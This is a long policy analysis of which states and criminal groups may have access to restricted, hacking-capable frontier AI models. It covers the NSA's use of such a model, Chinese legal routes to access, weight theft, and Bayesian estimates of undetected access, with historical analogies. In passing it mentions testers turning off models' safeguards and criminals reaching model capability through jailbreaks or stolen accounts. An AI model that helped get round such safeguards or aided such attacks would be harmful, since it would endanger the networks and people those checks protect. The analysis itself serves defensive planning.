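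Moonshot published the weights 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, three days before the predicted period ended. An equivalent may have arrived as early as August if Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3. The simple calculation worked here, with an error of perhaps two months, but one success does not show that it will work for the next big jump.

Not everyone can afford to run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a model of roughly three trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K3, so a private copy would probably cost about as much to run. A lone hacker who can't afford that can rent the model through someone else's service, but the service may keep records.

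Many serious flaws in widely used software also came to light in October, and people online named the wave "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his view of the danger from open-weight models because of it. The timing fits the predicted dates, but it is weak evidence that criminals had caught up. Defenders with Mythos also find and report flaws, so reports would be expected to rise anyway.

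### Whether Mythos was "uniquely good"

More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter in June asking the US government to lift its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the effort, and the signatories included people from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* calls Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". It adds that many signatories regularly use other models, including open-source ones, for the same work.

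These people attack and defend systems for a living, and they were right about other closed models. AISI saw GPT-5.5 make a jump comparable to Mythos Preview's in the same month. By July, four closed models on public sale had completed The Last Ones, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. There was also some evidence that they were right about smaller models. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that the security firm Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller, cheaper public models. But reproducing a published discovery is easier than making it, because the researcher knows there is something to find.

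The letter was wrong, or at least premature, if it meant that open-weight models were as good. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the best of them in June, "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models. It reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average, and like Kimi K3 it produced no full exploit from the Chrome flaws. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued later that month that open-weight models had already made restricting Mythos pointless. The July tests show that this claim was several months premature.

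The closed models' scores also overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them, because the testers in the July comparison had turned off the US models' safeguards. So in June, a professional with approved access could choose from several models of roughly Mythos's ability, but a criminal would have needed a jailbreak or a stolen professional account to get that ability from any of them. A planner has to consider the criminal's situation, whereas the letter describes the professional's.

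### What exclusive access is worth to an attacker

Many attackers would gain little from the best model. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that even Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. A gang that extorts such companies can make up for a weaker model by trying more times. At Kimi K3's test success rate of one in ten, the gang would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with two for a model that succeeds seven times in ten. AISI estimates that a full run of GLM-5.2 on the same test costs $46, so 22 attempts at that price would cost about $1,000.

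In a real network, however, each of the 21 failures would give defenders a chance to notice the attack. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The better model is therefore most useful against organisations that watch their networks closely, where an attacker may get only one or two attempts. It is also very useful for tasks the weaker model can't do at all. Kimi K3 got 32% of the available credit on the Chrome flaws, compared with 76% for the leading US models, but it produced no exploit that would have given an attacker control.

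How long the advantage lasts depends on how the attacker gets access. Someone who took over a partner's account on 7 April would have had Mythos Preview almost seven months before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of similar ability. The thief in the earlier example, who needed until 24 October to copy Mythos Preview's weights, would have been only eleven days ahead, and few intelligence services would risk a major operation for that.

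Being the only attacker with a model is also less of an advantage if defenders have the same model. By late September, the organisations in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws, and each fix left an intruder with that model one fewer flaw to use. The most useful flaws for an attacker are in software that no Glasswing partner maintains, or whose users are slow to install fixes.

The most capable models keep improving. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and AISI points out that Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. An intelligence service that wants to stay a few months ahead of everyone else needs access to each new restricted model soon after it appears. Some governments can get that access without theft because the developers give it to them.

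## Governments that have access by agreement or by law

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and protects American government ones. Since the spring of 2026 it has had Mythos, a restricted frontier model, with the consent of the developer, Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, which relays the *Financial Times* and earlier reports, lists the agency among the first 40 organisations to get the model through Project Glasswing. The NSA first searched its own systems for flaws, then Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive operations.

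It is less clear whether the NSA has attacked anyone with Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the agency already uses the model offensively and that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers there to adapt it. TechRepublic says it is unclear whether Mythos is used in live operations. Both outlets rely on the same *Financial Times* report, so neither confirms the other. Anyone defending a network that the NSA might want to enter should still assume live use, because an agency with a working tool and engineers to adapt it has little reason to explore the tool without using it.

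The NSA kept its access during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, to which the agency belongs. Earlier in 2026 the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that no American company had received that label before. A public dispute between a developer and a government is therefore poor evidence that the government lacks the developer's models.

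Other American agencies have official routes to access. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, though developers may decline. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), vetted public-sector security teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 since 30 November in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud region for American government work. The teams can use the model, but it stays on Amazon's machines.

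### The OpenAI model at Los Alamos

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced a partnership to "install" OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its supercomputer, Venado. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes the same plan, which included help from Microsoft. By 28 August, the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 on it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine for national security work, such as studying how plutonium ages.

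Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentions weights, but the weights must be on Venado if the model runs there. That gives the government physical possession of them, because it controls the building, the network and the chips. OpenAI cannot monitor a classified system the way it monitors ChatGPT. Neither party has published the terms, so outsiders do not know whether the laboratory may alter the model or remove its safeguards, or whether OpenAI encrypted the weights to prevent that.

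Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, eighty times as many as Hyperstack used to run Kimi K3, so the laboratories have ample computing power for a large model. Their model, o3, is old. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory's announcement, and by December 2026 anyone can download something much better. However, the laboratories could get newer models under the same arrangement.

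Public evidence establishes that the NSA has used Mythos, but it is unclear whether the agency possesses the model's weights. Classified networks normally have no connection to the public internet, so a model that searches them has to run inside a classified environment, unless the testers build a replica of the network elsewhere. Amazon runs separate data centres for secret American government work, and a copy of Mythos may have been in one of them. In that case, Amazon would still hold the weights.

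### What Mythos did to classified systems

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Some people online took his remark to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA.

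An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run a test together. Mythos identified certain flaws within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

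The official's version is the safer one to use. Warner made his remark in a speech arguing for compulsory testing of new models. He was repeating what Rudd had told him, and someone retelling a technical briefing could easily turn "found a way in" into "broke in". The official said only that finding the flaws quickly did not imply exploiting them quickly, which leaves open whether Mythos exploited them. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, whose article had spread Warner's remark, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take it literally. In Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he adds that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

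The NSA's testers had permission to be on the network, while a foreign spy would first have to get onto it. The test is therefore good evidence that well-guarded systems contain flaws Mythos can find quickly, but weak evidence that a spy with Mythos could get into them from outside.

### Allied governments

Britain's access is the most public of any ally's, because AISI publishes its results. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. It failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, though AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A newer version later completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI has not published the terms of its access,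 but tests like these require only the ability to use the model. AISI is also a research body, and its work informs British intelligence about what Mythos can do without letting it use Mythos against a target.

Allies can also lose their access suddenly. The June order against foreign nationals cut off AISI, according to Straight Arrow. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. The European Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026). Australian security agencies had access for about two weeks before the order. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reports that they were still without it in early July,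 and that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

Unlike these governments, some private companies kept their access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* cites a Bloomberg report that some early partners, including the industrial security firm Dragos, kept Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. Information Age also calls the Australian version a preview, so either Anthropic cut off some foreign users of the preview anyway or the magazine confused the preview with the model the order covered.

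| Government body | Model | Use or possession | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Mythos | Use; possession unknown | Reportedly exploring offensive operations in June 2026 |
| Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia | OpenAI's o3 | Possession, on terms nobody has published | Running since August 2025 |
| Vetted US public-sector security teams | Mythos 5.2 | Use | Available since November 2026 |
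| UK AISI | Several versions of Mythos | Use | Cut off in June 2026; later published a comparison with Mythos 5 |
| Australian security agencies | Mythos | Use | Not restored by early July 2026 |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | Use | Confirmed in September 2026 |

At the G7 summit, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Chatham House expects this to make other countries more afraid of falling behind in cybersecurity. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the June order may be only the beginning of such controls.

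### How China's government can reach Chinese models

China's intelligence services and army can download the best models that Chinese companies publish, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, without any special arrangement. Legal powers and political ties matter for obtaining what is not public, including unreleased models, customers' requests and help from the engineers who built the systems.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence services ask for that help. The law does not mention AI models, and Article 7 limits the duty to assistance "in accordance with law", so its scope is open to argument. In practice, a company that wanted to refuse would have little chance of winning in courts that answer to the Communist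 Party. There is no public case of an intelligence service using the law to obtain a model, but the secrecy duty would probably keep any such case from becoming public.

Officials also deal with the developers routinely. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that AI services for the Chinese public must pass a government security review and register before launch. The review mainly covers what a service may tell the public, and no public evidence shows that regulators collect model weights or pass them to spies. Chinese company law also provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies, which gives the state a channel for informal requests. The claim that the state has used this channel to get a model is a presumption.

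Military demand is better documented. Reuters reported in June 2025 that a senior US official accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and related bodies. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.3, on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise the army. Zhipu called the allegation baseless. A tender that mentions DeepSeek shows that a military body wants the model, but not that DeepSeek helped, because a contractor can install published weights without asking the company. Anthropic found a probable military user among Moonshot's customers, but this is evidence only that the military used a commercial service.

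Planners should therefore treat it as practically certain that China's intelligence services have the country's published models, and as very likely that they can get unpublished ones. This access matters more as Chinese models approach the American frontier.

### Chen Yixin's warning about Mythos

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In September 2026 he published an article on AI risks in the journal of China's internet regulator. Martin reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that endangered China's critical infrastructure. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China or discuss China's own hacking.

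His article should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether his ministry has access to Mythos, because he would be about as likely to write it either way. Without access, he would naturally warn about a dangerous foreign tool that he could not examine, and object, as he did, to export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". If his spies were using Mythos every day, he would still want the operators of power grids and railways to fix their systems, and could not tell them that the ministry had tried the model itself. He would also have reason to repeat his usual complaints about American restrictions, since dropping them might make people wonder why.

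The timing is little evidence either. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) describes a similar signed article by Chen in the same regulator's magazine the previous September. *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure* (Liu) reports on another that also warned about AI. The 2026 article came out a day before China's National Cybersecurity Week opened, so Chen would probably have published something that week whether or not Mythos existed.

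His silence about attacks is just as ambiguous. China may not have suffered any, or it may have found an intrusion but been unable to tell which model wrote the exploit. It may also have preferred not to let the NSA know what it had detected.

*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) offers slightly better evidence that China lacks access. It reports that officials privately worry about a model they cannot get, but an intelligence service that had gained access to Mythos would tell very few officials. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon", but he was promoting his own company's alternative (Trivium China, *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"*, 2026). These statements do show that China has a motive to get Mythos. China's top intelligence official considers the model important enough to name in public,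 so his ministry has presumably considered how to get it.

### States outside both circles

A government that belongs to neither group may face both the NSA with Mythos and Chinese intelligence services with the best Chinese models. Being allied with one side gives limited protection. In 2013 the government of Germany, a close US ally, confronted Washington over evidence that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Lawfare describes a report by the security firm Bitdefender on a group that used seven families of remote-control malware against governments across Central Asia. Bitdefender has medium confidence that the group is linked to China.

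Such a government can try to get Mythos for its own defence, but it then depends on Washington, which cut off even Australia. It would also be sending details of its weakest systems to an American company that keeps the traffic for 30 days, and American authorities might obtain them by legal order. A service hosted in China carries the same kind of risk under China's intelligence law. The government can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but the model would be somewhat weaker and the government would have to pay for the chips.

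Which attackers a defender should plan for therefore depends on where it is and what it holds. A hospital in Ohio can reasonably leave out the NSA, but a telephone company in Jakarta should plan for both services because both might want to listen in on its network.

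## Estimating access that has not been detected

The telephone company in Jakarta can learn from the press that the NSA has Mythos, but not whether Chinese or Russian spies are using the model through a stolen login or have a copy of its weights, because a careful intelligence service would leave no evidence for reporters to find. The company can still estimate the chance of either. Writers on this question start from one of three positions, and each implies something that outsiders should be able to observe.

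### Three positions and what each predicts

The most alarming position is that capable states have probably already stolen leading models. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) call all the leading American labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party's spies have access to them. Harris and Harris run the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including people who had hacked for governments. In an earlier inquiry from 2022 to early 2024, unnamed lab insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

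Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is often cited for the same view, but his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) is mainly a forecast. He expected key research secrets to leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by the middle of 2026. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe behind them. The essay also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that he assumed China gets "nightly downloads" of American AI research.

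The best case for presuming theft, which doesn't rely on unnamed insiders, is that China has thousands of hackers and a strong motive, and the developers do not claim that they can keep such a state out. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, adds that if a startup could break into OpenAI in July, a state could do far more. The lack of a public case is not reassuring, because most state attacks may go undetected. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, argued in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that they do. His evidence is that most targets in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of break-ins.

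Someone who believes that a model has been stolen without detection should expect to see almost no evidence at first and to learn of the theft years later. They should also expect the theft to have some visible effects. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* lists what China could do with a stolen model, such as find zero-days, write malware that evades detection and help Chinese developers build their next models.

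That last effect is hard to reconcile with how Chinese AI companies behaved in 2026. Alibaba ran thousands of accounts to collect Claude's answers, and Moonshot and DeepSeek used tricks to recover the reasoning that Anthropic hides. A company with Claude's weights could have generated the same answers and reasoning on its own chips without risking a ban, so these companies probably did not have the weights. An intelligence service might still have had them without sharing them, although national security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might well hand stolen technology to its leading companies.

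A more cautious position is that the record shows use of frontier models but no theft, and that use is usually enough. This position has by far the most evidence. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) covers eight months of such cases, from espionage to bulk copying. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* mentions 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan. Researchers with a private copy of an equally good model would hardly have sent such work to an American company's servers, so at least this part of China's military apparently had no such copy.

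Using a model also takes far fewer resources than stealing one, which requires a major operation and then chips and engineers to run the copy. If this position is right, developers should keep finding hijacked accounts and stolen keys, and stolen weights should remain absent even from criminal markets, where somebody would eventually try to sell them. So far, this has happened. But developers compile most of the record from their own servers, where they can see use but not a stolen copy running elsewhere, so the record would contain many cases of use and few thefts even if thefts were fairly common.

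The remaining position is that undetected access matters only briefly, because equivalent models become available within months. Anthropic describes Chinese labs as "not far behind" on model intelligence, and anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5 about five months after Anthropic released it. If this position is right, a theft should make little visible difference, and attacks should become more capable everywhere soon after each strong open-weight release, including attacks by groups that could not have stolen a model.

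This is true of any particular model but not of the frontier as a whole. Since 7 April, Anthropic has always had a restricted model that no open-weight model matched. A hospital that stopped worrying about Mythos Preview in November still has to consider Mythos 5.2.

The positions conflict less than their supporters suggest, because the first is mostly about possessing a frontier model, the second about using one, and the third about having equivalent capability. A foreign intelligence service might have used Mythos through a contractor in May, failed to steal the weights in August and downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A planner therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of access.

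### How much silence should change an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise an estimate given new evidence. Here, the evidence is that nobody has reported any sign of access. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that before considering this evidence, a planner gives a foreign intelligence service a 20% chance of having access to a restricted model. If the service has no access, there is a 98% chance that no sign of access appears and a 2% chance of a false alarm. If it does have access, there is a 70% chance that it is careful enough to stay undetected.

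In 1,000 hypothetical worlds, the service has access in 200 and goes undetected in 140 of those. It has no access in the other 800, and no sign of access appears in 784 of those. A planner who sees no sign is therefore in one of 924 worlds (140 + 784). The service has access in 140 of these, so seeing no sign lowers the planner's estimate from 20% to about 15%.

As a formula, the revised chance of access is

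(p × u) ÷ [p × u + (1 − p) × c],

where p is the starting chance of access, u is the chance that an attacker with access stays unseen, and c is the chance of seeing no sign if there is no access. For the intelligence service this is 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.784), which again gives 15%.

Criminal groups find it harder to hide their access than states do, because they have to contact their victims to get paid, and their members brag, quarrel and get arrested. If a group with access would stay undetected only 20% of the time, it has access and no sign appears in 40 of the 1,000 worlds. The revised chance that it has access is 40 ÷ 824, or about 5%. The lack of signs is therefore quite reassuring about a criminal group, though it barely changes the estimate for a state.

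The next table shows the result for other starting chances and other levels of care, with c kept at 98%.

| Starting chance of access | Stays unseen 20% of the time | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| 50% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 48% |
| 80% | 45% | 67% | 74% | 79% |

If a state is careful, the initial estimate of the chance that it has access matters far more than the lack of detection. Someone who starts at 80%, as Gladstone AI might, drops only to 74%, and someone who starts at 5% drops to 4%. Both can reason correctly and still disagree for years, so they would do better to argue about what the initial estimate depends on, which is how many attempts states make, how often attempts succeed, and how much states want the model.

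The false alarm rate has little effect on the estimate when no sign appears. If false alarms happened 10% of the time instead of 2%, the estimate for the careful state would be 16% instead of 15%. The rate matters much more when a sign does appear. With a 2% rate, a sign raises the estimate from 20% to 79%, because the state has access in 60 of the 76 worlds with a sign. With a 10% rate, a sign raises the estimate only to 43%. At 30%, signs appear equally often with and without access, so they provide no evidence either way. Because newspapers now carry stories about AI and hacking every day, a 2% rate is believable only for signs that meet a high standard, such as a developer's admission or a criminal charge, and the rate for rumours may be higher than 30%.

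The 70% chance that the public hears nothing combines the chance that nobody notices the access with the chance that whoever does notice keeps it secret. If the first is 50% and the second 40%, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. Both could be higher. RAND's experts thought that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states had never become public, which would put the total nearer 90%. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect. At 90%, public silence lowers the estimate only from 20% to 19%.

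Each further year of silence usually adds less evidence that a state has no access, because a spy whom nobody caught in the first year is more likely than average to be a good one. If the state instead had an independent 30% chance of exposure every year, and false alarms stayed at 2% a year, five silent years would lower the estimated probability of access from 20% to about 4%. Mythos has also been public for only eight months.

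### The Soviet bomb

American analysts had a similar problem in the 1940s. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates tried to estimate when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In October 1946 the office expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

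OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy, estimates that spies brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all passed on secrets from Los Alamos, and none of them knew about the other two. Meanwhile, American security officers caught several people leaking from laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. Anyone who counted only the known cases would have concluded that the defences were working fairly well. Someone who counted only the accounts on Anthropic's list of bans could make the same mistake.

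Investigators have also examined an actual spy and found nothing. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, the British security service checked Fuchs after he returned to Britain in 1946 and cleared him. Decoded Soviet messages exposed him in 1949. MI5 then opened his mail and tapped his telephone, but still found nothing incriminating. If a search can miss a known spy, its failure to find anything should hardly change anyone's estimate of undetected access, however thorough the search looks.

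The analysts' larger mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would have to do things the American way. They based their estimate on the American timetable and trusted old geological surveys that showed little rich uranium ore on Soviet territory. In 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and the quantity was enough to extract up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts knew all this but kept their estimate, because the ore surveys implied that the Soviets could not have that much uranium. In July 1950, six months after Fuchs confessed, they still didn't believe that espionage had helped the Soviets.

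A State Department note attached to the July 1949 estimate shows how misleading a lack of evidence can be. Its author had definite proof that the Soviets were making heavy water, which one type of reactor needs, but "not even low grade rumors" that they had reactor-grade graphite, which another type needs. He added that nobody could rule out a graphite reactor, and the plutonium in the Soviet test that August came from one.

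The situation with AI is similar in some ways. Frontier developers also employ thousands of people, a few of whom might help a foreign state out of conviction or for money. An analyst who argues that China can't have a Mythos-class model because it lacks chips is reasoning much as the analysts who trusted the ore surveys did. The Soviets also benefited from knowing that a bomb could work, and every AI company has known since April that a model can write exploits overnight.

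But a bomb test is impossible to hide for long. By the spring of 1949, the United States was routinely running a network to detect fallout, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. Burr writes elsewhere that, eleven days after the Soviet test, the head of the CIA told President Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific. Nobody has to test a stolen model in the open, and running it produces no fallout. A stolen model can also be used much sooner. The Soviets had to build reactors before they could use what Fuchs gave them, whereas a thief with the weights, suitable software and enough chips could be using the model the same day. However, a frontier model is out of date within months, while the design that Fuchs stole was still useful years later.

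### The NSA tools that a Chinese group used first

In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that belonged to the Equation Group, a name for hackers linked to the NSA. Two years later, Symantec's *Buckeye* revealed that a Chinese espionage group had been using a version of one of these tools since March 2016. The tool, DoublePulsar, is a backdoor, a program that keeps a hidden way into a computer open. The Chinese group had therefore used the tool before the leak, but there was no public evidence of this until about three years after the first known use.

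Nobody outside knows how the Chinese group obtained the NSA's tools. CERT-EU's *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' computer security team, says the method is unknown. ITPro's *Chinese hackers used 'stolen' NSA tools a year before they were leaked* reports a theory that the group, rather than stealing the tools from the NSA, intercepted an NSA attack in progress, captured the tools and built its own versions. Threatpost notes that these versions differ from the ones that the Shadow Brokers released, which fits that theory.

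A hacking tool has to be sent to the target's computer, where the target may capture it, whereas a model stays on its owner's servers and only its output is sent out. If China captured an exploit that the NSA had written with Mythos, it would have that exploit and perhaps some new ideas, but no access to Mythos. The precedent is therefore weak evidence of how often states steal models. It does show that a capable group can use a rival's secret for years without public exposure, and that knowing a group has the secret doesn't establish how the group got it.

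### How often others find the same flaw

Suppose a company in Project Glasswing uses Mythos to find a flaw, then sees hackers exploit it before it is fixed. This suggests a leak, but the hackers may have found the flaw independently. Well before Mythos, researchers measured how often such coincidences happened.

Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study, examined more than 200 zero-days that a private group had found and kept secret. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in browsers and Android phones, and estimated that a second party independently finds 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. Part of the difference probably comes from the software, since many researchers constantly search browsers for flaws. The RAND study also couldn't count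 outsiders who found a flaw and kept it secret, so its rate is a minimum.

At RAND's rate, outsiders would find about 30 of every 1,000 unfixed flaws within six months without a leak. At the rates in *Taking Stock*, they would find about 80 to 105. Glasswing's members have found more than 10,000 flaws, and although they fixed some quickly, outsiders are bound to find some of the same flaws independently.

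The true rate at which people independently find the same flaw is probably higher now. Human researchers have different habits and look in different places, but two people who run similar models on the same program will often find the same flaw, because whatever makes it easy for one model to find makes it easy for the other. An attacker who exploits a flaw that Mythos has found may therefore have used only an open-weight model on the same program.

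### The SharePoint attacks

Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws before it publishes the fixes, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations. Microsoft saw the first attempts on 7 July, a day before it released its fixes, and blamed three groups based in China. The fixes were incomplete, and later that month the attackers broke into hundreds of organisations.

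Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro noted that Microsoft had told its partners about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He thought a leak from the partner programme was the likeliest explanation. Some members were Chinese companies, and Microsoft had expelled one Chinese member in 2012 for leaking. Microsoft reportedly investigated the possibility of a leak, and then restricted what it sent to some Chinese members, but it has not publicly confirmed one.

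The timing is suspicious, but less so than it looks. If others rediscover 20% of flaws within a year, the chance that they find a given flaw in a given two-week period is about 0.9%. If the programme handles a thousand flaws a year, others would find about nine of them during the two weeks before their fix. If one finder in ten is an attacker, such a coincidence would happen about once a year. A researcher had also demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, which is another possible source. I still think a leak is more likely than not to explain attacks that began on the day of the last notice, though the dates alone can't settle it.

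Microsoft's programme resembles Project Glasswing in that both give a long list of members something valuable before everyone else. But Microsoft sends out information, which one email can leak permanently, while Anthropic provides access to a model and can cut it off. Glasswing's members also hold lists of unfixed flaws, which can leak just as Microsoft's notices can. A spy who stole such a list would have many of the benefits of Mythos without access to the model.

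### Signs that should change the estimate

Each sign in this table would be more likely if an attacker had hidden access, but each can also be explained without it.

| Sign | What it could mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One group uses an unusual number of zero-days | It has a restricted model | An open-weight model, a purchase from a broker, better detection by defenders, or chance |
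| A rival developer's models suddenly improve | It has stolen weights | Distillation, more chips, its own research, or tuning to the tests |
| A defector describes a stolen model | The service has one | The defector is repeating gossip, or exaggerating to be more valuable |
| An AI researcher leaves for a rival country | The researcher took secrets along | Salary, family or visa trouble |
| Prosecutors charge someone with stealing from an AI company | Weights may have gone too | The thief took documents or chip designs |
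| Hackers exploit a flaw that a Glasswing member found and hasn't fixed | The member has a leak | Independent rediscovery |

A run of zero-days is the sign of undetected access that a planner is most likely to see, but chance produces such runs more often than people expect. Suppose attackers normally use five zero-days against a given product in a quarter. If the attacks are independent, there is about a 3% chance of seeing ten or more in one quarter. But people watch many products, and across 40 like this one, there is a 73% chance that at least one has such a quarter. A run is stronger evidence if somebody named the group or the product in advance, or if the zero-days are of a kind that no open-weight model has produced in tests, such as full browser exploits.

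Kimi K3.1 Pro's match with Mythos 5 should raise the estimated likelihood that weights were stolen only slightly, if at all. Moonshot had ways to train a model to hack without stolen weights, and K3.1 Pro arrived about when expected from the usual capability gap. A thief who had taken Mythos Preview in the spring could have caught up much faster.

Defectors have settled such questions before. Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in 1945 with documents that exposed Allan Nunn May, one of the atomic spies. The documents mattered more than his word, because a defector who needs asylum has a strong incentive to exaggerate. People also move in the other direction. The physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, who had been a spy, left Britain for the Soviet Union in 1950 and continued to deny his spying. Most AI researchers who move to China surely have nothing to hide, so a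 move by itself is very weak evidence of spying.

Criminal charges are reliable evidence of the crimes they cover, but they come late and often not at all. Linwei Ding was convicted more than three and a half years after he began copying Google's files. American investigators learned of Hall's spying in the early 1950s but never charged him, because a trial would have revealed that the United States could read Soviet messages. The public heard about him only in the 1990s. A government that learned about stolen weights from a source inside Chinese intelligence would have the same reason to keep quiet. The absence of charges for stealing weights is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

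### Weighing a single anonymous source

The only public claim that China had access to Mythos comes from one unnamed person quoted by Semafor. To weigh a claim like this, a planner should ask how much more likely the report would be if China had access than if it didn't. If the report would be twice as likely, the planner should double their earlier odds that China had access.

The 15% in the example of the careful state corresponds to odds of 15 to 85. Doubling them gives 30 to 85, or a 26% chance. If the report were three times as likely when true as when false, the chance would be 35%, and if ten times, 64%.

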